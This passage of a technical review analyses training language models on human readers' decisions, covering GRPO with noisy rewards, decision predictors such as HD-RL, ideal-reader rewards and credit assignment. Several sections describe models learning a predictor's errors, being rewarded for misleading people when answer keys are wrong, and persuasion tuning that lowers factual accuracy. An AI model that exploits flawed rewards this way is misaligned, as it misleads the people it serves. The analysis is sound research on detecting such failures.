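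These numbers depend heavily on τ, which hardly anyone has measured. Half the variance would be signal with 24 decisions if τ were 10 points, and with 384 if it were 2.5 points.

### Why noise slows learning without misdirecting it

The reward from one decision is r = p(x, e) + ε, where the noise ε is 1 − p when the reader is right and −p when the reader is wrong. The average of ε is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0 for every explanation, so the noise doesn't change the average step. With enough samples, the model moves in the same direction as it would if we knew every p(x, e) exactly.

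The main difficulty is getting enough samples. Suppose that half of the model's explanations cite a source the reader can check, and that doing so raises accuracy by 5 points. If we knew each explanation's true accuracy, we would need about 12 explanations for the estimated effect to be two standard errors from zero. With one decision per explanation, we need about 1,500. The calculation is the same as for comparing two explanation systems, because the update in effect compares the explanations that have a feature with those that don't.

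Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how such noise affects GRPO when each response is either good or bad. Their measure of a noisy reward is

J = (chance that a good response gets a reward of 1) − (chance that a bad one does).

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. If half of a model's explanations lead 65% of readers to the right answer and the other half lead 55%, then τ is 5 points and J is 0.10. In large groups of responses, the average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, this difference is 2 for a perfect checker and 0.2 for a single decision, so training on single decisions shifts the model toward good explanations about a tenth as fast.

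According to this analysis, a model with any J above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards, a model with J = 0 drifts at random, and one with J below zero gets worse. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise also worsens the end point when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty pulls the model back, and a weaker signal balances that pull after less improvement. In their formula, the log-odds of writing a good explanation settle at J/(βσ) above where they began, where β is the weight of the penalty. With J = 0.10 and β = 0.2, a model that starts with 50% good explanations ends with about 74%. With β = 0.04, it ends with about 99%, so a developer who trains on single decisions needs a light penalty.

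### Steps that turn noise into bias

Noise is guaranteed to average out only if the advantage is a linear function of the reward. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation makes it nonlinear, because the standard deviation depends on the same noisy rewards.

With one right-or-wrong decision per explanation, the damage is limited because the better of two explanations of the same case still gets the higher advantage on average. But dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each case counts, so the model no longer maximises average accuracy over the cases. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for a group of eight with one correct decision, this division roughly triples the advantages. When half the group is right, it only doubles them. In groups of eight, improving accuracy by a point on a claim that 90% of readers get right therefore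 counts about 1.25 times as much as on a claim that half get right. In very large groups, the factor is 1.67.

The division does more harm when the right answer is uncertain and the reward is a probability score, such as the Brier score. Suppose readers predict whether a patient will recover, and the true chance is 60%. Four of eight explanations lead readers to report 60%, and the other four lead them to report 95%. If the patient recovers, the first four earn 0.84 and the others earn 0.9975. If the patient doesn't recover, the first four earn 0.64 and the others earn 0.0975. On average, the explanations that lead to 60% earn 0.76, and those that lead to 95% earn 0.64. But after the division, every advantage is +1 or −1. The overconfident explanations get +1 whenever the patient recovers, which is 60% of the time, so training reinforces them.

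Bereket and Leskovec observed this failure when they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect cells. With standard GRPO, the model's stated probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, they were off by about 4, and the share of correct yes-or-no predictions was nearly the same. Clipping caused no bias in their experiments. The training method in *AlphaBet* (2026), which teaches models to forecast events, also subtracts the group's mean without this division.

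Taking the logarithm of a noisy average causes a similar problem. Shu and colleagues' reward is 1 + log q, cut off at −5, where q is a predicted probability that the reader decides correctly. If a developer replaced q with the observed share of correct decisions, one decision per explanation would give a reward of either 1 or −5, which is only a rescaled version of right or wrong. With several decisions, bad luck would lower the reward more than good luck would raise it. An explanation with a true accuracy of 65% and four readers would get an average reward of 0.43, while one with a true accuracy of 60% and hundreds of readers would get 0.49. Having more readers would therefore give the worse explanation the higher average reward.

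Even without noise, the logarithm changes the goal, because raising accuracy from 20% to 25% on one case increases the reward 3.7 times as much as raising it from 80% to 85% on another. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward penalises low probabilities more heavily and suggest comparing it with a reward that uses the predicted probability directly.

A third common shortcut is to keep only the highest-scoring explanation in each group and train the model to imitate it. With eight explanations, one decision each and τ = 5 points, several usually tie for first, and a randomly chosen one of them has a true accuracy only 0.4 points above average, while the best of the eight is typically 7 points above. The shortcut also favours explanations with variable scores. Under the Brier score in the patient example, an overconfident explanation gets the top score 60% of the time.

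The safest choice for raw decisions is to subtract the mean and skip the other steps. Bereket and Leskovec show that the result is, on average, the true advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a factor that is the same for every explanation.

### One decision each, or several

A developer with a fixed number of decisions D can collect one on each of D explanations or K on each of D/K. The noise in the average update comes from two sources, the real differences between explanations and the chance in the decisions. Leaving out a constant, its variance is

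(τ² + σ²/K) / (D/K) = (Kτ² + σ²) / D,

where σ² is the variance of one decision. K appears only in the first term and raises the variance, so one decision per explanation is best. The table uses a budget of 27,120 decisions, τ = 5 points and 60% accuracy.

| Decisions per explanation | Explanations | Signal in each reward | Variance of the average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,120 | 1% | 1.00 |
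| 4 | 6,780 | 4% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2,712 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 96 | 282 | 50% | 1.98 |
| 369 | 73 | 79% | 4.79 |

Concentrating the decisions on fewer explanations makes each reward much more reliable but the update less reliable. The update is only slightly less reliable with up to about ten decisions per explanation, so a developer can reasonably collect a few for other reasons, such as checking for confusing explanations.

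If writing an explanation and training on it costs c times as much as collecting one decision, the best number of decisions per explanation, K, is about √(96c). One decision per explanation is best until c reaches about 0.02, and about ten are best when c is 1. A short explanation usually costs far less than a person's time, which favours collecting one decision per explanation.

Most public preference datasets similarly contain only one label per pair of texts. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels per pair it would take to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the probability that people prefer one text over the other. For probabilities between 30% and 70%, it would take 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence level, which they consider too much work. They argue that single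 labels bias the training of the reward model, which imitates people's preferences, and they get better results by discarding pairs that an initial reward model scores as nearly equal.

Their calculation shows how poorly one label measures one pair, but a reward model learns from all the pairs together, so errors on individual pairs can cancel. Neither their experiments nor the ones below compare one label per pair with several per pair under the same budget. The advice to collect one decision per explanation therefore rests on the derivation, which assumes that the update is linear in the reward. Anyone who keeps the logarithm should collect more decisions per explanation or replace the raw average with an estimate that accounts for noise.

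### Experiments with noisy rewards

Researchers have tested noisy rewards mainly in mathematics and programming, where they can train on corrupted rewards and evaluate with correct ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and reversed some test results during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. The table gives losses in percentage points, but the tasks and models differ, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

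| Error in the reward | J | Loss against clean rewards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results in 10% of groups reversed | 0.8 | 0.1 | Plesner and colleagues |
| All results for 10% of single programs reversed | 0.8 | 2.1 | Plesner and colleagues |
| Rewards for 40% of maths questions reversed | 0.2 | 3.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Programming rewards mostly rejecting good answers | 0.3 | 4.8, from 20.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
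| Programming rewards mostly accepting bad answers | 0.3 | 6.2, from 20.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| A model's own wrong answers in 10% of the answer key | – | 1.5 | Gupta and Joshi |
| A model's own wrong answers in all of the answer key | – | 9.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| A reward for any answer containing "python" | – | 85.0, from 85.6 | Gupta and Joshi |

The first two rows have the same error rate but different losses. Reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage exactly, so on average the advantages keep their direction and shrink to 80% of their size. Reversing single results also changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Errors in human decisions resemble single reversals because each explanation has a different reader. However, the comparison uses six training runs for group reversals and two for single reversals, so a loss of 2 points could partly be chance.

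The same amount of noise can also affect some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model whose accuracy collapsed when 30% of the maths questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues report losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments with independent reversals, depending largely on the model.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The model can't control whether a reader guesses right by luck, so most of the noise in human decisions is less harmful. Errors in the answer key are more dangerous, because if the recorded answers are wrong for a whole type of claim, the model is rewarded for misleading people about that type, and training on more decisions would only teach it to do so faster.

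Human decisions are also much noisier than most of the rewards in these experiments. The lowest J in the table is 0.2, while a single decision has a J of 0.10 when the explanations differ by 10 points. The experiments therefore suggest that training can tolerate some noise, but they are weak evidence that training on single human decisions would work.

Some researchers correct the reward instead of tolerating the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a test in which 10% of wrong answers earned a reward and 20% of right answers didn't. One of its corrections replaces each reward r with

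(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are those two error rates. Models trained with this correction did better than models trained on the noisy rewards, and nearly as well as with clean ones. For human decisions, the correction offers little. With a J of 0.10, the corrected reward would be (r − 0.55)/0.10, which is 4.5 for a right decision and −5.5 for a wrong one. It restores the size of the average signal but makes the noise ten times larger too, so after subtracting the group's mean it does the same as a tenfold higher learning rate.

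### A reward that hardly varies between explanations

Even a noise-free reward can train a model slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a model is likely to write, even if the reward ranks them perfectly. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to one over the cube root of the variance of the reward between outputs, so a hundredfold smaller variance raises it about 4.6 times.

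The researchers used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several weaker imitations of that reward model, and on a version that kept its ranking of outputs but compressed the differences between scores. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The model trained on it improved much more slowly than models trained on rewards that had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own outputs. In longer runs, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

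The useful variance in decision-based rewards is τ², the variance of the explanations' true accuracies. The 0.24 from luck in single decisions doesn't separate better explanations from worse ones. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't help either, because it enlarges signal and noise equally. A developer can instead make the explanations differ more, for example by sampling them with different instructions or lengths. Doubling τ from 5 to 10 points raises the signal from 1% to 4% of the variance in one decision.

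### What a full training run would cost in decisions

Shu and colleagues trained on 1,130 texts, 25% of their 4,520. They went through these texts three times, with eight candidate explanations per text each time, for a total of 27,120 explanations.

| Decisions per explanation | Total decisions | New readers needed per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,120 | 24 |
| 96, for half the variance to be signal | 2.6 million | 2,304 |
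| 369, for a 95% interval of ±5 points | 10 million | 8,856 |

The last row follows from 0.24 × (1.96/0.05)² = 369. Shu and colleagues took four months to collect 21,263 decisions from volunteers. At that pace, collecting one decision per explanation would take about five months, and collecting 369 per explanation would take more than 150 years.

A run with one decision per explanation is therefore feasible. If volunteers made an average of 8.7 decisions each, as they did in that study, it would take about 3,100 of them. Repeated decisions by the same person do little harm if each reader gets explanations at random, because a skilled reader is then no more likely to see one kind of explanation than another.

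The 27,120 decisions would be enough to learn some general lessons about how to explain. If half of the explanations share a feature, such as naming a specific phrase in the text, we could estimate its effect on accuracy with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. But each text would have only 24 decisions. Comparing 12 explanations of a text that have the feature with 12 that don't gives a standard error of 20 percentage points, so the model could hardly learn which kinds of explanation work best for a particular text unless the same kinds work best for similar texts.

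Waiting for people also slows training, because the model must learn from one batch of explanations before it writes the next. Shu and colleagues used batches of 128. If each batch contained 128 explanations, the run would have about 210 rounds, and collecting the decisions for each round would take most of a day at the volunteers' pace. The decisions would also be hard to reuse, because a second run would produce different explanations and need another 27,120 decisions. Shu and colleagues collected fewer than that to fit their decision predictor, which can then score any number of new explanations without waiting for people.

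## Training a model to predict decisions and rewarding its predictions

Shu and colleagues had about four decisions for each set of hints about a text, far too few to tell whether those hints work. But hints about different texts resemble one another. If pointing out a spelling mistake makes readers of many posts answer "human", it will probably do the same for a post that only four people have read. A decision predictor is a model fitted to all the recorded decisions at once, so it can use such similarities. It estimates how likely a recipient is to decide correctly after reading a given explanation. Training then uses this estimate as the reward instead of the raw decision.

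Simple regression shows how much pooling can help. If a regression has k adjustable numbers and we fit it to N decisions with variance σ² each, chance gives its predictions an average variance of

kσ² / N.

If the regression fits a separate number for each of the roughly 5,400 pairs of text and hints, it is averaging each pair's four or so decisions, and the typical chance error is 25 percentage points. If it describes all the pairs with 100 shared features instead, the error falls to 3.4 points. But if those features leave out something important about what makes hints work, the regression will be wrong about it however many decisions we collect.

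### From 21,263 decisions to a reward

Shu and colleagues call their method HD-RL. It has five steps:

1. They took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote a new post from a summary of each one. They set aside 60% of the 4,520 texts for collecting decisions, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for a final trial.
2. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1) wrote hints for each text in the first part. Every hint starts with "Look for", and none states a verdict. The researchers kept the two least similar sets per text.
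3. The 21,263 decisions came from 2,452 unpaid volunteers. The website showed the least-judged pairs first and revealed the right answer after each decision.
4. The researchers fitted a predictor to these decisions.
5. They used its predictions as the reward for a model that writes new hints.

The predictor uses Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to process a text with its hints. Qwen's last layer represents them as 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each turn these numbers into a probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the predictor averages the five probabilities. The researchers leave Qwen unchanged because retraining it on so few decisions could make it memorise chance patterns in the data. The small networks could also overfit, since each has about 1.3 million weights, so the researchers switch off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training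 step.

The predictor estimates what readers will answer without seeing the right answer, which is used afterwards to calculate the reward. If the predictor expects 60% of readers to answer "AI", the predicted accuracy q is 0.6 for an AI-written text and 0.4 for a human-written one. The reward, 1 + log q, is 0.49 or 0.08 respectively. The model that writes the hints doesn't receive the right answer either, so it has to work out from the text which answer to hint at.

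With a predictor, the training procedure can score all eight candidate sets of hints for a text in moments. Random variation in individual readers' decisions no longer affects the comparison directly, but the predictor's errors do. GRPO can magnify small errors because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the predictor gives four candidates 60% and the other four 61%, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if it had given them 50% and 70%, so a one-point error can determine what the model learns from that text.

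On held-out texts, Shu and colleagues' predictor guessed readers' answers correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a version fitted without the hints. Always guessing "human" would be right about 60% of the time, because readers called 61.2% of the human-written texts and 58.8% of the AI-written ones human. The texts alone therefore add less than a point, and nearly all of the predictor's advantage comes from the hints, as a reward for hints requires. An even more informative measure would be how often the predictor correctly ranks two sets of hints for the same text, because reinforcement learning uses that comparison.

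### What the trained hints did for readers

In the final trial, 693 people made 7,455 decisions on 678 new texts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen, which differed only in their training.

| What the training rewarded | People | Accuracy, all texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted decisions of simulated readers | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
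| The model's own verdict being right | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Another language model's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

These are estimates from the mixed-effects model. Most of the advantage is on AI-written texts, where it is at least 12 points. On human-written texts, the advantage over the simulated-reader version is under 5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

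The second row is the most useful comparison because that version used the same pipeline, but with 21,263 decisions that Qwen made while playing a reader. The simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time, and the real readers 51.3%. Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen can already recognise AI-written text, so its decisions contain little information about which hints help someone who can't. The 8.6-point gap is good evidence that the human decisions were worth collecting.

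The preferences used for the fourth version came from Qwen, not people. When Qwen compared hints for AI-written texts, 83.6% of the ones it preferred pointed to signs of human writing. People might have chosen differently, so the trial doesn't show whether decisions are a better training signal than human preferences. The trial also had no group without hints, and the volunteers' earlier 51.3% can't serve as a baseline because they had read hints then too. We therefore don't know whether the three weaker versions helped readers a little, had no effect or made them worse.

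The group sizes also differ more than chance alone can plausibly explain, though Shu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to random assignment. If each person had the same chance of joining each group, we would expect about 173 people per group, and 230 and 119 are both about five standard deviations away from that. The website may have used unequal probabilities or added some versions later, which could be harmless. It would be more serious if people in some groups were more likely to leave before their first decision, because those who remained might then differ in skill or patience across groups.

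Even if the gain is real, some readers may simply have picked up the model's opinion from the wording of its hints, which can reveal a verdict that the hints don't state. For an AI-written post in the voice of a student struggling with a project, HD-RL's hints pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers", while the version trained on Qwen's preferences pointed to "emotional authenticity". The version of Qwen trained to give correct verdicts classified 85.7% of test texts correctly, so a model of this size can form opinions accurate enough to help readers. Comparing readers' accuracy when the hints suggested the correct verdict with their accuracy when the hints suggested the wrong one would show how much of the gain depends on this.

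### Is the noise ceiling really 72.9%?

If 70% of readers answer "AI" after seeing a certain text and its hints, the best guess about the next reader is "AI", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average accuracy of the best guess over all pairs of text and hints. Shu and colleagues estimate it at 72.9%, so their predictor's accuracy of 71.0% looks close to the best possible.

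They calculated the ceiling by taking the more common answer for each pair and counting how many of that pair's decisions agreed with it. The trouble is that each decision helps to choose the majority it then has to match. Suppose that readers simply toss a fair coin and each pair has four of them. All four agree in 2 of the 16 possible outcomes, three agree in 8, and they split evenly in 6. On average, the decisions match their own majority

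(2 × 100% + 8 × 75% + 6 × 50%) / 16 = 68.75%

of the time, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time.

Shu and colleagues don't correct for this, but we can do so from their published figures. Assume that each pair has four independent decisions, and that a share p of all possible readers would answer "AI". Writing s for p(1 − p), the expected agreement with the majority is

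1 − s − s².

This gives 68.75% when p is one half and 72.9% when s is 0.222, a split among readers of about 67 to 33. If every pair had this split, the true ceiling would be 67%. If the split varies between pairs, the ceiling is lower, because lopsided pairs raise the agreement figure more than they raise the ceiling. The ceiling can't be below 60%, since always guessing "human" achieves that.

A score of 71.0% on new texts is therefore about 4 points higher than any predictor should be able to reach. The test covered around 4,250 decisions, so chance would explain a difference of only about one point.

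The Brier scores (lower is better here) lead to the same conclusion. No predictor can have a lower expected score than the average of p(1 − p). The published minimum of 0.17 is estimated from the same four or so decisions per pair, and the variance within such a small sample is on average only about three quarters of the true variance. Correcting for this raises the minimum to about 0.23, which is above the predictor's published score of 0.18.

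Both calculations assume four independent decisions per pair. The average was 3.9, and showing the least-judged pairs first should have kept the counts close to that. The published figures could be compatible if most decisions came from pairs with about eight decisions each, but that seems unlikely. Dependence between readers wouldn't reconcile them, because if something made the readers of a pair answer alike by accident, the 72.9% would overstate the ceiling even more. Overlap between the fitting and test texts can't explain the result either, because even a predictor that knew the exact share p for every pair couldn't beat the ceiling.

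The test may have scored the predictor against the majority answer for each pair rather than single decisions. If readers split 67 to 33, the more popular answer matches the recorded majority of four readers about 74% of the time, with ties broken at random, so an accuracy of 71.0% would be possible. The paper's formulas compare each prediction with one recorded answer, which could be either a majority answer or a single decision. One of the published figures could also be wrong.

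Shu and colleagues released their data, so anyone can settle this by counting how often two readers of the same pair disagree. On average, they disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time, and half that rate is the lowest possible Brier score, with no correction needed. The published ceiling implies that readers disagree about 45% of the time.

The answer affects how much there is to learn from such data. If the corrected ceiling is right, the share of readers answering "AI" varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. That would also be an upper limit on τ, the typical difference between hints for the same text, which determines how much signal a reward contains. If the Brier score of 0.18 is right for single decisions, the standard deviation is more than 20 points, and hints matter far more than most experiments on explanations suggest.

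### Errors that don't average out

If a predictor's estimates are typically off by 10 points, each one is about as accurate as the average of 24 real decisions. Scoring the 27,120 explanations in HD-RL's training run that accurately with real readers would take about 650,000 decisions.

A predictor's accuracy on one explanation doesn't show whether its errors average out over many, though. Suppose the predictor overrates hints that quote the text by 3 points, when quoting makes no difference. With one real decision on each of the 27,120 explanations, the estimated effect of quoting would be near zero. The predictor's estimate would still be 3 points however many explanations it scored, and the model would learn to quote more.

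Such errors are likely to grow during training because the explanations change. Shu and colleagues fitted the predictor to hints by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, and tested it on new texts with hints from the same three models. During training, the predictor scored hints by Qwen, whose style changed as it earned higher rewards. The penalty for drifting from the original Qwen limits this change, but it keeps the hints close to Qwen's old style rather than to the style of the other three models.

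Choosing the highest score also favours candidates that the predictor overrates. Suppose eight candidates have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the predictor's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the top-scoring candidate will appear to be 10 points above the mean but will be only 5 points above it. If the errors are twice as large, it will appear to be 16 points above the mean but will be only about 3 points above it. Noisy human decisions cause the same problem in a single selection. Over thousands of training steps, however, the noise in real readers' decisions averages out, while the predictor's errors keep rewarding the same mistakes.

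### How hard to optimise against a predictor

The damage depends on how freely the training can change what people see, and the earliest studies allowed little change. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to adjust only two numbers. People answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, then saw advice and could revise their answers. From 7,871 such answers, the researchers fitted one small network to predict whether someone would change their answer at all, which people did about half the time, and another to predict by how much.

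They then used these networks to find the best way to display the advice. The two numbers changed how confident the advice looked but not which answer it recommended, and the best setting exaggerated the confidence. In a new experiment with people in the UK, the exaggerated version, compared with the honest one, raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on photographs of cities. The advice was right about 90% of the time on those tasks, so pushing people to follow it helped. The US experiments showed smaller gains on tasks with less accurate advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use yet.

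Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, changed only when people received advice. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their release before trial. The researchers used 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 people to train a model that predicts when an algorithm's estimate will be better than the person's. They then tested the model live on 1,096 new participants. In 74% of cases, it correctly chose whether to show the algorithm's estimate, compared with 58% for random timing.

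People also changed in response to the system in the live test. With selective advice, participants' first estimates were at least as good as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who never got advice. Noti and Chen had fitted their model to people who worked without the system, so their data did not include this improvement. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, gave the predictor a larger role in training by weighting each error in the advice by the chance that the person would accept it. They tested this only with simulated people, so it is unclear how real people would respond.

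In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last study), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is gentler than reinforcement learning because the persuading model doesn't change. A reply can become at most 12 or 20 times as likely as before, so the predictor mostly scores the kinds of replies it was fitted to.

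The selection raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The small Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. For the most advanced models, the average gain was 0.6 points, and one of the two studies found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models' replies are more alike, which leaves the predictor less to choose between. That fits the result in the previous section that a model learns slowly from a reward that varies little between outputs.

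They also fine-tuned the openly available models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, to imitate what had worked. This added only 0.3 points, which was not significant. One likely reason is that a conversation can look persuasive because the person was easy to persuade, or because their ratings happened to shift. A model trained to imitate the top conversations learns from these chance successes too, whereas a predictor fitted to all 56,283 conversations can average over them.

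Giving the predictor information about the recipient helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried using people's age, politics and reasons for their opinions in several ways, including in the predictor, and personalisation never gained more than 1 point. It is still unclear whether personalising explanations would help, since the benefit from hints varied considerably between people in the toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues.

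Belief change is also a different target from accuracy, because the model gets the same reward whether it moves people towards the truth or away from it. In the openly available models, selecting persuasive replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A decision-based reward would not reinforce false claims that lead readers to wrong decisions, but it could still reinforce false claims that happen to lead to right ones.

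### Rewarding what an ideal reader could do

Guo and colleagues' method, ComplLLM, trains a model to point out findings in a text that add to a recommendation the decision-maker already has. It does not predict human behaviour. In their toxicity task, a finding might be that a reply promotes violence. The recommendation is a label from one group of annotators, and the right answer is the majority vote of all annotators.

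First, a language model lists the findings in every text, and a regression estimates how the findings and the recommendation together predict the right answer. The researchers then ask what an ideal reader would do, meaning someone who knows these probabilities and always takes the best action. When at least one finding would improve that reader's decision, the reward is

(payoff with the findings − payoff with the recommendation alone) / (largest gain available for this case).

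Suppose the reader gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The annotators called a conversation harmless, and the regression predicts a 30% chance that it is toxic. An ideal reader would answer "not toxic" and get 0 if the conversation is in fact toxic. Pointing out the violence raises the predicted chance to 70%, so the reader answers "toxic" and gets 1, and the model gets the full reward of 1. The model gets 0 for a finding that raises the chance only to 40%, because the reader's answer stays the same, and 0 for a finding that isn't in the text. If no finding would help, the model gets 1 for pointing out nothing.

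Training on this reward used about 800 labelled conversations and no decisions by people who had read the findings. Guo and colleagues also subtract the group's mean reward during reinforcement learning without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the magnified errors described above. The remaining errors come from the language model that lists the findings and from the regression. The method may also miss rare findings, because it discards any that appear too few times to estimate well.

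In the toxicity trial with 232 people, everyone saw the annotators' label, and ComplLLM's findings raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.9%. Accuracy was 48.0% with findings from a method that ignores the recommendation, and 48.2% when people saw the prediction of a model trained directly on the right answers.

That last result is a problem for any reward based on an ideal reader. By the researchers' measure, the direct prediction was at least as valuable as the findings, but it didn't help people. The annotators' label matched the right answer for 84.7% of the test conversations, so participants who simply copied it would have scored far above 50%, unless the study used unusually hard conversations. On the test set, ComplLLM's findings raised the ideal reader's accuracy from 84.7% to 87.8%. Real readers gained 11 points, probably because the findings drew their attention to parts of the conversation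 they had overlooked or misjudged.

Unlike an ideal-reader reward, HD-RL can use data to learn which useful information people ignore, but it needed 21,263 decisions and depends on a predictor that may be wrong. Nobody has compared the two on the same task. They could also complement each other. For example, one could use the ideal reader to choose what an explanation should mention and human decisions to choose how to say it.

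### Checking the predictor with fresh decisions

A developer who trains against a predictor can find its errors by showing the newest explanations to people. The simplest check compares the average predicted accuracy with the share of real decisions that are correct. Detecting that the predictor is 5 percentage points too optimistic takes about 750 independent decisions. Comparing two systems takes more, because the prediction isn't noisy. If repeated decisions by the same people triple that number, as in the two 2026 trials, the check takes about 2,300 decisions, which Shu and colleagues' volunteers would make in about two weeks.

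An average can hide the errors that matter most for training, which occur when the predictor overrates some candidates for a text more than others. If it overrates all eight candidates by 5 points, the error disappears when the training procedure subtracts the group's mean. To test for uneven overrating, the developer can take many texts, show readers either the candidate with the highest predicted accuracy or the one with the lowest, and measure the real gap in accuracy.

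In the example with eight candidates and errors of 5 points, the predicted gap between the best and the worst is about 20 points and the real gap is about 10. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 700 independent decisions, or perhaps 900 if each person judges some texts with each kind of candidate. The ratio of the real gap to the predicted gap, here one half, measures how far to trust the predictor's rankings. If this ratio falls during training while predicted accuracy keeps rising, the model is probably learning the predictor's mistakes. The developer can then add the new decisions to the data and refit the predictor before continuing training.

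People change too, so a predictor can become outdated even if the explanations stay the same. Guo and colleagues note that seeing helpful findings may teach people to spot them on their own, which would make the findings less useful later. Showing some readers a fixed set of old explanations throughout would separate the effect of such changes from the predictor's errors on new explanations, since results for the old ones can change only if people do.

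Shu and colleagues collected 2,488 decisions on the trained hints, enough to check average accuracy. They published the observed accuracy, 65.6%, but not the predictor's estimate for the same hints, so we can't tell how much of the predicted improvement occurred with real readers.

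## Working out which part of an explanation helped

Even a perfect decision predictor would score an explanation only as a whole. A set of hints in HD-RL has two to six bullet points, and the reader answers once, after reading all of them. A right answer doesn't show whether the hint about spelling mistakes helped, whether the one about emotional wording nearly misled the reader, or whether the reader ignored the hints. Other explanations combine a verdict, several claims, a source, a stated confidence, a tone and a length. Credit assignment means working out which of an explanation's features changed people's decisions.

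The usual training procedure makes no attempt at this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an explanation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With reward r and baseline b, the policy gradient step is therefore

(r − b) × [∇ log π(token 1) + ∇ log π(token 2) + …].

Training scales the update for every token in an explanation by the same factor, so if one hint leads the reader to the right answer, the useless hints next to it also become more likely. Over many explanations, this error averages out for hints that appear as often beside good hints as beside bad ones, but not for features that usually appear together, such as citing a source and being long.

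### Switching parts on and off at random

The most reliable way to find out what a part of an explanation does is to randomly assign people to see the explanation with or without it. Suppose an explanation of a claim can have six features (a verdict, a source, a quotation, a counterargument, a stated confidence and a summary) and each one raises accuracy by 5 points.

An ablation study compares the complete explanation with six versions that each lack one feature. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 independent decisions per version, or about 10,300 for all seven. Because the complete explanation is in all six comparisons, it makes sense to give it more readers. Giving it about 2.4 times as many as each other version reduces the total to about 8,700.

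A factorial design randomly switches each of the six features on or off for each reader, independently of the others. That gives 2⁶ = 64 versions, and 2,940 decisions are only about 46 per version, far too few to judge each one. But about 1,470 readers see a source and 1,470 don't, and the other five features are about equally common in both groups, so comparing the groups estimates the effect of the source. The same comparison works for the other features, so all 2,940 decisions help estimate each of the six effects.

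Ablation and factorial designs can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a source and a quotation each reveal that a claim is false, so that accuracy is 50% with neither and 65% with either or both. Removing either one from the complete explanation then leaves accuracy unchanged, so a developer who relied on the ablation might drop both and lose 15 percentage points. In the factorial design, the source adds 15 points for readers who see no quotation and nothing for the rest, so its average effect is 7.5 points.

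A language model can easily write 64 versions of an explanation, but someone has to check that they all make sense. Sixteen well-chosen versions are enough to separate the six main effects from one another and from any interactions between pairs of features.

### When one part changes what another does

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. To estimate an interaction between the source and the quotation, we take the source's effect among readers who see the quotation and subtract its effect among readers who don't.

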